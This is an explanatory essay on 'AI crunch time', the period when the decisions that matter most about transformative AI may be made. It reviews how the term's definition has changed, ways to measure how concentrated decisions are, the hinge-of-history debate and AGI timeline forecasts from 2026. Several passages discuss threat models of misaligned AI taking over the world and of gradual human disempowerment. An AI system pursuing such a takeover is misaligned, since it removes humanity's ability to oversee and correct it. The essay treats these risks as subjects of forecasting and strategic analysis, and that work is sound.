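# AI crunch time: estimating when the decisions that matter most about AI will be made, by whom, and where to direct effort

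## What "AI crunch time" means and where the idea came from

"AI crunch time" means a period of one to twenty years in which people make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. Luke Muehlhauser gave the phrase that meaning in July 2021, when he led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

The idea helps people who want AI to go well decide where to work and when to act, such as whether to join a government now or study for three more years, and whether to donate money this year or keep it. The timing of these choices makes little difference if the decisions that matter are spread evenly across a century, but if most of them fall within a few years, holding the right job in those years could be worth more than decades of effort at other times.

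*Transformative AI* means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, used a broader definition in *Components of strategic clarity* (2022), counting any system with "extreme and practically irreversible effects" on society's long-run course, including systems that pose an existential risk. Both definitions depend on a system's effects. A system that could do every job in an economy but sat unused in a laboratory would not count, so test scores alone cannot establish when transformative AI arrives.

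Muehlhauser wrote for readers who accept *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now. That view is contested. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Michele Loi, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argue against building AI governance on what they call longtermist abstractions, though they say they take long-term risks seriously. Readers who agree with them can still use the idea of a crunch time, though they might well rank the decisions differently. The idea requires only the belief that the outcome of transformative AI matters and that people can still change it.

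### A funder's three bottlenecks

Muehlhauser's post *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) starts from a problem at Open Philanthropy, which had made grants on AI governance since about 2015 but had struggled to find good enough ones to spend as fast as it wished. He used "governance" to mean the norms, laws, politics and institutions that will shape what AI does to society, as distinct from the technical problem of making AI systems do what their designers want. He attributed the foundation's difficulty to three bottlenecks.

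One was a shortage of people. From a 2019 survey of effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), Muehlhauser estimated that a few thousand people worldwide would call themselves primarily longtermist. He compared this with about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States. Only some of those longtermists had the skills and interests needed for AI governance. So the great majority of the foundation's governance grants went to people who, as far as he knew, didn't sympathize with longtermism and might never have heard of it.

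That mattered more because funders could not tell those people what to work on. The field lacked what Muehlhauser called strategic clarity, meaning knowledge of which "intermediate goals" (nearer aims such as a particular policy or line of research) would make good long-run outcomes more likely. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with veterans of the field and found very little consensus on which would even do more good than harm. They also disagreed on more basic questions, such as whether faster or slower AI progress is safer, and whether anyone could reliably align a broadly superhuman system built by roughly current methods. He thought agreement might have shrunk over the previous few years, perhaps because there were more veterans and therefore more views. A year later, Maas (2022) described the same lack of clarity in *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance*,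 with disagreement on matters ranging from background assumptions to what to do in the near term.

The obvious remedy is to fund research that would settle which goals are worth pursuing, but Muehlhauser's remaining bottleneck was that such research is hard to delegate to people who do not think about the questions from a longtermist perspective. In a minority of cases, this is because the findings could be dangerous to spread. More often, he wrote, it is because the purpose behind a question changes how a researcher approaches it. The three problems therefore reinforce one another. Outsiders could do the work if the goals were clear, but clarifying the goals takes longtermist researchers, who are few.

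Someone who cannot tell whether a policy would help or harm has weak grounds for spending a career on it today, but can still prepare to act well once its likely effects are clearer. Muehlhauser therefore suggested, among other things, building skills and credibility for later use. AI crunch time was his attempt to estimate when they would be needed.

The reasoning assumes that clarity will come before the decisions are made. Muehlhauser expected it to come partly from research and partly from watching events rule out some scenarios. But he reported that several people, including himself, had tried for years to produce it and that it was "not clear" they had much to show for it. If clarity comes late, well-placed people will reach the decisive meetings without knowing what to ask for. They may still do better than people who aren't at those meetings, but the case for waiting would be much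 weaker.

### The 2021 definition and guesses

Muehlhauser defined an AI crunch time as a period of 1 to 20 years "when the decisions most impactful on TAI outcomes might be made" (TAI being transformative AI). He called such a period plausible and stopped short of predicting it. His guesses apply only if one occurs before 2100:

- It most likely begins between 2025 and 2060.
- It most likely lasts 2 to 15 years.
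- Three groups make many of the most impactful decisions. The first is technology and national security policymakers in the US, China and a few other jurisdictions. He named the UK, the EU, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as candidates, the last three because they lead in parts of the chip supply chain. The second is leading AI firms with access to very large amounts of computing power, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The third, which he marked with a "perhaps", is a few key semiconductor firms. Here his examples included the chipmaker TSMC and ASML, which builds chipmaking machines.

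These ranges are wide enough to allow a crunch time that runs from 2025 to 2027 or one that runs from 2060 to 2075. Muehlhauser's guesses assume that a crunch time happens before 2100, but he did not say how probable that is, or what probability he meant by "most likely". Anyone who wants to turn his guesses into a probability distribution has to add their own numbers.

He also wrote in a footnote, "I won't argue for these guesses here." Elsewhere in the notes he lists the research that had most informed his thinking, much of it on when advanced AI might arrive, but he does not derive the dates from it. The dates are best read as the judgement of a well-placed observer, to be checked against other evidence. His broad categories of decision-maker have held up better than the names he gave as examples. When Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster and former Open Philanthropy grantmaker, discussed the safety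 plans of the leading AI companies in late 2025, she named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Muehlhauser's examples do not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

In another footnote, Muehlhauser warned that even if crunch time falls within a reader's lifetime, many of the most impactful decisions might come before it, although it may be hard to know so far ahead which decisions those are or which options are best. This seems to conflict with a strict reading of his definition, which makes crunch time the period when the most impactful decisions are made. A charitable reading is that crunch time is when important choices are most frequent and people can recognise them as important. Earlier choices may matter as much, but people can't plan their careers around decisions they can't yet identify.

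The post does not list the decisions it has in mind. A commenter called Lone Pine later offered a list beneath an essay by the researcher Rose Hadshar, *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023). The decisions range from releasing a particular model on a particular day, which might be up to a handful of engineers, to publishing or withholding source code, to passing laws on AI. The list also includes deciding to prepare a plan for an AI system that behaves badly. That decision is only useful if someone makes it before the emergency, which is a small example of what Muehlhauser's footnote describes.

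### How the meaning shifted

The phrase had a different meaning before Muehlhauser took it up. Four months earlier, Eli Tyre had posted *How do we prepare for final crunch time* (2021) on the forum LessWrong. Tyre built on a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that the whole human species was already in crunch time, like a student in the hour before a final exam. Tyre used "crunch time" for this century and "final crunch time" for the last few months to few years before the deadline, when researchers might do most of the work of aligning AI. Tyre later regretted the wording, because readers remembered the post but dropped "final", and "crunch time" came to mean a short period in the future instead of the present.

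Hadshar's January 2023 essay stays closest to Muehlhauser. She asks the reader to picture all the decisions that affect transformative AI, spread over time and varying in importance and in how easy they are to influence. She defines crunch time as a period when important decisions cluster, and leaves open whether one will happen. She also makes explicit that some people can influence a given decision much more easily than others can.

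Later in 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI strategy researcher, defined crunch time in *Slowing AI: Crunch time* as the time "shortly before critical models are deployed". He examines the claim that an extra month then is worth more than an extra month earlier. By then, he suggests, AI systems are strong enough to help with safety research, people have a better idea of what the dangerous models will look like, and governments are paying attention. The field is also more crowded. He concludes that crunch time is "roughly" more valuable than the time before it, but how much more depends on the goal and is unclear even for particular goals. Because his definition counts back from a model's deployment, a crunch time comes before any critical deployment, whether or not many decisions are concentrated there.

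Cotra uses "crunch time" to mean the period when AI is rapidly accelerating AI research inside AI companies. In an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025 and released in February 2026, she argued that progress that would otherwise have taken ten, twenty or thirty years might then arrive in a year or two, or even in six months. She said the first systems to speed up research this much might not be very dangerous, but by default society could have about 12 months before extremely powerful and uncontrollable ones. She hoped that companies and governments would use that window to put AI to work on protective tasks, and said she would much prefer to stretch it to ten or twenty years.

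Cotra's default of 12 months is at the bottom of Muehlhauser's range of 1 to 20 years. He had in mind a period long enough for someone to build a career toward and then serve in, whereas hers would end before a newcomer could finish a degree. Advice that suits one of these periods can be useless for the other, so readers have to find out which one is meant. Maas's literature review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, starts from the broader observation that debates about advanced AI often lack clarity over their key terms.

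### Same facts, different verdicts

In spring 2026 Nathan Labenz rebroadcast the Cotra interview on his own podcast under the title *It's Crunch Time* and told listeners that "crunch time is arguably here now". As evidence, he cited Cotra's statement in March that forecasts she had made in January were already starting to come true. He also cited Anthropic's new Mythos model, which had reportedly found previously unknown security holes in every major operating system and web browser.

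Suppose two listeners accept all of this and also agree that human researchers still direct most of the work at AI companies and that progress has not yet sped up tenfold. The first uses Muehlhauser's definition. She thinks that governments and firms are now settling who may use such models and under what safeguards, that these choices will be hard to undo, and that few later ones will matter as much, so she concludes that crunch time has begun. The second uses Cotra's definition and concludes that it has not, because he sees no sign yet of decades of progress happening within a year. A benchmark result or leaked memo would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what the phrase means. They would do better to drop the phrase and ask each other which decisions are open this year.

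### Capability timelines

A *capability timeline* is a forecast of when AI will be able to do some stated thing, best given as a probability distribution over dates. For example, Cotra predicted in the same interview that AI will outperform the best human experts at any task a person can do remotely from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. A crunch-time estimate instead forecasts when the most important decisions about AI will be made.

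Choices about an AI capability can come well before or after the capability arrives. The timing of the choices and the arrival of the capability are easy to confuse, especially in Cotra's usage, because her crunch time starts with a capability. Her own example of an early choice is ordering protective equipment and vaccines against engineered diseases. Factories and stockpiles take a long time to build, so someone has to order them before AI makes the threat acute. Choices could come late if, as Cotra worries, a company with a large lead kept its best systems for internal use. Everyone outside the company would then still be deciding on old information after the capability existed.

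People in different jobs can face their main decisions about the same AI capability years apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose everyone knew that AI would automate AI research in 2031, and that a law on how companies may use such systems takes three years from first draft to enforcement. To have the law in force by 2031, legislators would have to act in 2028. The head of an AI company might face the main choice in 2031, when the system works and someone must decide what to do with it.

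Even a perfect timeline would also leave open how much is at stake on the predicted date. Cotra recalled a panel where seven or eight of about ten speakers thought it more likely than not that AI would do everything humans can do by 2030. Eight of them then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed some of them, they retreated to a much milder interpretation of their prediction. Someone with the milder view has a short timeline but little reason to expect a crunch time.

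People nonetheless move quickly from short timelines to the belief that it is crunch time. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called his newsletter *Crunch Time for Humanity* after coming to think that transformative AI might be years rather than decades away. The inference is natural, but it also requires the premise that choices still open today are among those that matter most. Hadshar presumes that people with very short timelines believe crunch time is happening now "or has already happened", but they can't determine which from a timeline alone.

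## Will the decisions be concentrated in one period at all?

People can plan for a crunch time only if the important decisions fall close together, and they may not. Hadshar's picture of decisions spread over time suggests a way to measure how concentrated they are, although she gives no numbers. One can score each decision on its importance, meaning how much it changes the outcome of transformative AI, and on how much a particular person can influence it. Multiplying the two scores gives the decision's value to that person as a target for effort. Adding up these values for each year gives a curve, and predicting a crunch time means predicting that most of the total will fall under one narrow peak.

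A decision already in the past scores zero on the curve, however important it was, because nobody can influence it. Decisions that nobody sees coming also score low, as Hadshar notes in a footnote. Influence varies from person to person, so the curve does too.

### Measuring concentration

As an invented example, suppose the decisions about AI over the next 20 years have a total importance of 100 units, leaving influence aside for now. One possible measure of concentration is the length of the shortest run of consecutive years that holds at least half of those units.

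- If the importance is spread evenly, at 5 units a year, the run is 10 years long.
- If there is one peak, with four adjacent years at 15 units each and the other sixteen at 2.5, the run is 4 years long. (Three of the peak years hold only 45 units.)
- If there are two peaks, with years 3, 4, 13 and 14 at 15 units each and the rest at 2.5, the run is 10 years long again.

So the measure is the same for an even spread and for two separate crises. Comparing one decade with another would not distinguish them either, because every ten-year run holds exactly 50 units in both cases. A second figure that does distinguish them is the smallest number of years, adjacent or not, that together hold half the importance.

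| Spread | Shortest unbroken run holding half | Fewest years holding half, adjacent or not |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 10 years | 10 years |
| One peak | 4 years | 4 years |
| Two peaks | 10 years | 4 years |

Whether the decisions are spread evenly or fall in two peaks matters to someone choosing a career, and an estimate of crunch time's duration alone leaves this out. If the decisions are spread evenly, any ten years of work are as good as any other ten, but with two peaks she needs to be in a useful position twice and has eight quiet years in between to study or change jobs.

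The value of a year's effort also depends on how much influence a person has that year. In the spread with one peak, suppose the peak falls in years 11 to 14, and a legislative aide has six times as much influence during the first ten years, while few other people are paying attention, as she has later. Each of her first ten years is then worth 6 × 2.5 = 15, the same as each peak year. Her effort is worth the same in each of the first fourteen years, so she has no reason to save it for when the decisions are most important. An engineer whose influence grows as the systems near completion would have a sharper peak than the one in the original spread.

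### Spreads that make the idea misleading

The most important decisions may already have been made. Governments and companies might, for example, have let a few firms gain a lead that nobody can now undo. The importance of the remaining decisions might still have a clear peak, but the whole curve would be lower. If 80 of the 100 units of importance were in the past and the other 20 fell within four years, measuring the concentration of those 20 alone would still give a short crunch time. People who have chosen to work on AI can use the measure to decide when to do it, but not to decide whether AI is the best use of their effort. Someone who believes that most of the importance lies in the past should compare work on the remaining decisions with work on other causes, or look for ways to make a settled outcome less harmful.

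Human influence could instead decline gradually, without any dramatic moment. Hadshar mentioned this possibility in 2023, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues later developed it at length in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human labour and thought. Firms make things that people want because people have money to spend, and people have that money mainly because they can do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century.

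If AI replaces human work, money no longer flows mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to serve them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say. Companies that keep humans closely in charge lose ground to competitors that don't. People also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the replacement. These losses reinforce one another, because those who gain economic power can use it to shape laws and opinion in favour of further automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process requires neither a sudden jump in AI capabilities nor a plot by AI systems, and they think it could permanently disempower humanity.

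Such a decline might be hard to notice. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people could grow richer through investments or government payments while losing influence over the economy, and growth figures would look excellent. In the harsher version, people would struggle to afford land, energy and food.

If people lose influence gradually, the earliest years are the most valuable time to act, and waiting for a crisis is the worst plan. Suppose each year's decisions are worth 10% less to a given person than those of the year before. Over 20 years, the first six then hold just over half of the total value. Measured by duration, crunch time would last six years and would already have begun, although nothing in particular happens at the end of year six and year seven is worth only a little less. But if people act at once, they use their influence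 when they have the most of it and know the least about how to use it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people are losing and finding ways to protect it, but they say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Their argument is about incentives, with little direct evidence on how fast or smooth the decline would be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If a war or a political backlash interrupted that progress, important decisions could be concentrated in the period when people chose whether and how to resume it. A slow decline could also include a few decisions that matter far more than the rest, such as whether the law lets AI systems own property.

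The curve might instead have many separate peaks. People would then benefit from keeping some resources in reserve after each one and building organisations that outlast a single emergency. Hadshar favours having companies and governments prepare plans in advance for various high-impact events, and these suit a series of crises as well as a single one. A series would also let people apply what they learn from one crisis to the next, but not if they had spent all their money and goodwill on the first because they expected no others.

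Finally, the peak may come at different times in different fields, as it did for the legislators and the company head in the earlier example. Hadshar doubts that individuals' curves diverge wildly, but she thinks the curves for people in government and people in AI labs might be reasonably different. She suggests that "crunch time" could still be a useful phrase within a field, such as AI policy work in Washington. People in different fields therefore need separate estimates, and a general call to drop everything would come at the wrong time for some of them.

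### Critical junctures

Political scientists have long used the term "critical juncture" for a short period in which choices have lasting effects. Capoccia's handbook chapter *Critical Junctures* finds that the competing definitions all include events in the distant past, usually concentrated in a short time, that have a crucial effect on outcomes much later. Historians of institutions use the concept to explain, for instance, why countries that faced similar crises ended up with different political regimes.

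In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen thought that many scholars used the term "critical juncture" carelessly. They defined it more strictly, as a period when people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. The period must also be short compared with the process it sets off. A decade can count if the outcome comes a century later, but not if it comes the following year.

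They also proposed a formula for how critical a juncture is:

$$C = \frac{P_1 - P_0}{1 - \ln P_1} \times \ln\frac{T_1}{T_0}$$

Here $P_0$ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, $P_1$ is its probability afterwards, $T_0$ is how long the juncture lasts, and $T_1$ is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome. The first part of the formula is larger when choices make the outcome much more likely and leave it close to certain. The second part is larger when the juncture is short and the outcome comes long afterwards. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to make explicit what scholars already argue about, and don't want historians to calculate scores with it.

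Suppose, again with invented numbers, that decisions about AI raise the probability of some outcome from 10% to 60%, and that the outcome arrives 40 years after they end. The score is about 0.99 if the decisions took two years and about 0.46 if they took ten. If they took two years but the outcome followed only one year later, the logarithm is negative and the period does not count as a critical juncture. Whether a crunch time meets this test therefore depends on the outcome. For example, the years in which companies build the first superhuman systems might fail the test if the outcome is whether those systems behave safely when first used, but pass easily if the outcome is who holds political power in 2100.

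Muehlhauser's definition of crunch time has no such requirement, so he would count a period of important decisions even if their effects were immediate. But several of Capoccia and Kelemen's warnings also apply to crunch time. They insist that scholars name the institution for which a juncture is critical, because a period that transforms a country's party system may leave its courts unchanged. This supports Hadshar's suggestion of separate crunch times for separate fields.

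They also warn against confusing a juncture with a tipping point, where a cause that has built up for a long time crosses a threshold and brings rapid change. Choices made at a tipping point may do little to alter that change. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the year in which people notice that they have lost control could be a tipping point. It would feel like crunch time, but decisions made then would come too late to change much.

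A period can be critical even if nothing changed in it. Capoccia and Kelemen count near misses as critical, meaning cases where people seriously considered a change and could have made it, but returned to the old arrangement. Capoccia had studied European democracies between the world wars, including some where leaders' decisions helped to prevent a collapse. Similarly, if governments came close to a treaty limiting AI and then dropped it, that year might be among the most important of the century even though the law didn't change.

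### Should any period be expected to matter so much?

A more general doubt applies to every claim that the present is special. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", because humanity will survive its most dangerous period only if it acts wisely in the next few centuries. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, William MacAskill (2020) argues that the hinge claim is quite unlikely, at least as he interprets it.

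MacAskill, also a philosopher, measures how influential a time is by how much good a person can expect to do by using a unit of money or effort directly then, rather than investing it for later. His version of the hinge claim is that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He chose this version because it bears on whether altruists should spend now or save. At a 5% real return, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold, so altruists who care about the distant future have a strong reason to save unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

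MacAskill's first argument concerns the *prior*, the probability someone should give a claim before looking at the specific evidence. He reasons as if each person were a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about ten million. A good randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance multiplies the odds by about three. The arguments for the hinge claim are informal and mostly about the future, and MacAskill doubts they deserve much more weight than such a trial.

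MacAskill adds that the claim that we live at the most important time ever is "fishy". Anyone whose reasoning leads there should suspect the reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. The reasoning may be biased because people notice the events around them more easily than those of other ages. MacAskill's example is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin in ancient China to crush his rivals because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

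His other argument is that knowledge keeps growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was just. MacAskill thinks that person would have done better to save any charitable money for people today than to spend it. People today may look just as ignorant to their successors, who will probably know more about the world and morality and so could do more good with the same resources.

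Toby Ord, a philosopher who had argued that humanity faces unusual danger, objected to the prior in comments on an early version of MacAskill's argument. A decisive event that can happen only once, and has the same chance in every century until it happens, is more likely to come early in history than late. Ord proposed a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point for someone who doesn't know how often a thing happens. After *n* centuries without the event, it gives a chance of 1 in (2*n* + 2) that the event comes in the next one. After 2,000 centuries of human history, that is about 1 in 4,000, whereas MacAskill's early version had suggested 1 in a million.

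MacAskill answered that the result depends too heavily on where the count begins. Starting 100 centuries ago gives about 1 in 200. He also objected that the method would have placed the most influential people in the past, and that it treats "most influential" differently from other superlatives such as "funniest". The objection about where to start is serious. The comparison with "funniest" is weaker for AI, because an AI takeover would leave no open decisions for later people, whereas a funny person doesn't stop later people from being funny.

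Andreas Mogensen (2022) also objects, in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity survives and goes on to have a vast population, whereas Parfit called the present a hinge because survival is in doubt. On MacAskill's version, anyone who knew they lived at the hinge could stop worrying about extinction, which can't be what Parfit meant.

Mogensen repairs the argument by saying that the *expected* future population is astronomical, which allows for a real chance of early extinction. This changes the prior a great deal, because the correct calculation finds the probability of being among the most influential in each possible future and then averages those probabilities, rather than averaging the population sizes first. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone gives a prior of about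 1 in 77,000, which is ten trillion times higher than the lowest figure in MacAskill's paper. The higher prior does much to answer the objection that no evidence could be strong enough to support the hinge claim. It does not make the claim likely, since raising its probability to one in ten would still take evidence that multiplies the odds more than 8,000-fold.

Mogensen also objects to the argument from growing knowledge. That argument relies on the claim that the present is more influential than any earlier time, which should have a low prior too by MacAskill's own method. It also depends on a clear distinction between spending and investing, which Mogensen can't find. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but he seems to count shaping a society's values as spending. People who care most about the far future do nearly everything for the sake of distant results,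 so nearly all of it could count as investment.

### A smaller claim about AI

The idea of crunch time does not depend on who wins this debate, because it compares decisions about AI with each other, over decades, and makes no claim about all people who will ever live. For example, if the 75 years to 2100 are divided into fifteen five-year periods, and each is equally likely to contain the most important AI decisions, the prior probability that the present period does is 1 in 15. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 14 would raise that to an even chance. MacAskill's hinge claim needed a factor of ten million to reach one in ten.

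The smaller claim also supports fewer conclusions. One of the fifteen periods has to be the most important even if importance is spread almost evenly, so the case for crunch time needs further evidence that this period holds far more than its share. Decisions can also be concentrated in one period without being very important. Someone could accept that AI decisions will cluster in the 2030s and still think the money would be better spent on disease or poverty.

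MacAskill's suspicion of flattering conclusions also applies here, though less strongly, since people who work on AI have obvious reasons to believe that their own years are the ones that count. His point about knowledge is a reason to wait a few years while the options become clearer, but it gives little support to waiting for centuries. If AI could soon bring about lock-in (an outcome that is very hard to reverse), money saved until after that may come too late to influence anything.

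MacAskill himself has given one of the fullest arguments for expecting the decisions to cluster. In 2020 he already thought that unusually fast technological and economic change was the best reason to believe the present is influential, because a society that invents things quickly is more likely to find the few technologies that decide its future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, applies this reasoning to AI. If AI can do the work of human researchers, it could produce a century's worth of new technology within a decade, and each major invention would bring choices that are hard to undo. The paper's examples include new weapons, the use of AI by would-be autocrats, the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space.

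The paper illustrates this by imagining that the events of 1925 to 2025 happened ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People and institutions would not speed up to match, so experiencing the same technological change would be like living through the century at its actual speed while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

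The thought experiment makes it plausible that the decisions would cluster, but it doesn't show that there would be a single peak. The decisive moments for weapons, digital minds and space resources could come in different years. But the same acceleration would shorten the gaps between them. If progress were ten times faster, two crises that would have come ten years apart would come one year apart, and a person planning a career could treat them as one. The argument also assumes that new inventions force quick decisions, but governments might agree to postpone using some technologies until they understood them better.

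Some of the valuable work would also fall outside the burst. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures are feasible only beforehand, such as agreements to share power once very advanced AI exists, because the parties may be unwilling to share once one of them is clearly ahead. A diplomat who could help negotiate such an agreement might do her most valuable work in years that seem quiet to people at the AI companies.

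## Estimating when the period starts

The diplomat who wants a power-sharing agreement before anyone is clearly ahead needs to know roughly how many years she has. Estimating this takes four steps: choosing an event that marks the start of the period, collecting probability distributions for its date, combining them, and using the result to estimate when the decisions around the event will be made, some of which come before it.

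### Choosing an event

People who talk about AI "timelines" may be predicting the dates of very different events. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), including the arrival of an AI system with some particular ability, humans dropping out of AI research, a visible AI takeover, and a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The point of no return would mark the end of crunch time. The main candidates for its start are full automation of AI R&D, the first AI able to cause a catastrophe, and the first binding choices by governments.

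*Full automation of AI R&D* is the point at which AI systems do essentially all the research and engineering that produces better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument for expecting decisions to cluster assumes that AI can do the work of human researchers, so this event is close to what they think would cause the clustering. Forecasters have also published dates for it. But it would happen inside a company, which might not announce it.

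A threshold based on AI's ability to cause a catastrophe is closer to what people fear. Toby Ord uses such a threshold in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). He estimates when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). He chose this threshold because plans that come to fruition after it would probably be disrupted. But nobody can observe an ability to take over the world until a system uses it, and experts could argue for years about whether a system has it.

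Ord accepts that such thresholds are vague. He compares forecasters to hikers who see a cloud on the mountain ahead. They are right to rope together for it, even though none of them will be able to say at which step they entered it. The concept is most useful when the threshold is still far off, and Ord thinks it is already debatable whether current systems count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI about as capable as people.

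The start of the period could be marked by binding government choices about AI, which are themselves decisions and whose dates anyone can look up. But the European Union adopted a binding AI law in 2024, so a forecaster would have to say which later choices count, and few forecasts of them have been published. This marker would also hide an important kind of failure, governments acting too late, because by definition the period would not start until they acted.

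Full automation of AI R&D is the most practical of the three, mainly because people have forecast it. Forecasts of somewhat more powerful AI can substitute, but their dates tend to be too late.

### What forecasters expect

The forecasting group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* revises its dates every few months, and it separates three milestones:

- An *Automated Coder* is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.
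- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is the closest match to full automation of AI R&D.
- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The forecasts changed little in August, when Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead reported better models and slightly more confidence (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median for it was about 2030.

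In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier. They all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by that month.

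The group then projected the new evidence forward in several ways. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, gave July or September 2027. A projection of the speed-ups that AI company staff report gave mid-2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Most of these results depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, and therefore on one company, so they don't independently confirm each other. METR called the 80% share a guess, and it removed some of its supporting evidence from the public version, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

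Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. He asks why METR's report changed anyone's views so much, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. If he is right, forecasters who already believed the companies should have changed their dates less.

Ramez Naam disagrees more deeply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he argues that tests select for tidy tasks that a machine can grade, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real work than the forecasts imply. He finds that the length of task AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* predicted. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published less detail. The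 most alarming forecast and the most detailed rebuttal therefore describe different companies, and comparable data from Anthropic would do a lot to settle the disagreement.

Most other forecasts are older than METR's report. *Timelines to what?*, a post on how to use timelines in career decisions, bases its odds of full automation of AI R&D on those of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. On the forecasting site Metaculus, members of the public predict when two versions of general AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with long timelines.

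| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, if nobody slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody slows down |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
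| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Cotra, to 80,000 Hours | October 2025 | AI better than any expert at remote work | Probably early 2030s |
| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Erdil | Cited by Ord in March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
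| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Metaculus offers a rough measure of how much definitions matter. Its two questions on general AI attract similar numbers of forecasters, and the forecast date for the more demanding definition is four years later. Greenblatt and Cotra date different events, and their estimates are only a year or two apart after adjusting for that difference.

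Different definitions cannot explain the widest gaps between forecasts, though. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best experts, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that beats nine professionals in ten. The harder milestone should come later, yet Lifland and colleagues give it a substantial chance before 2028, while the panel's median year for the easier one is 2050. The panel did answer before METR's report, and its question also requires most panelists to agree that AGI exists, which could add a delay. But Lifland changed his own median by only about three years in response to the report.

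In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely, so differing definitions don't explain their disagreement. Their curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal, but their medians were far apart. Careful wording would remove a few years of disagreement among forecasters. The rest is about how fast AI will improve, especially whether success on tests carries over to ordinary work.

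### The conditional trap

It is easy to read the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 as an even chance of AGI by 2050. But the panelists gave that date on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median panelist thought there was only an 80% chance of that. The chance by 2050 is therefore roughly

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

The unconditional chance reaches 50% only when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, some time after 2050.

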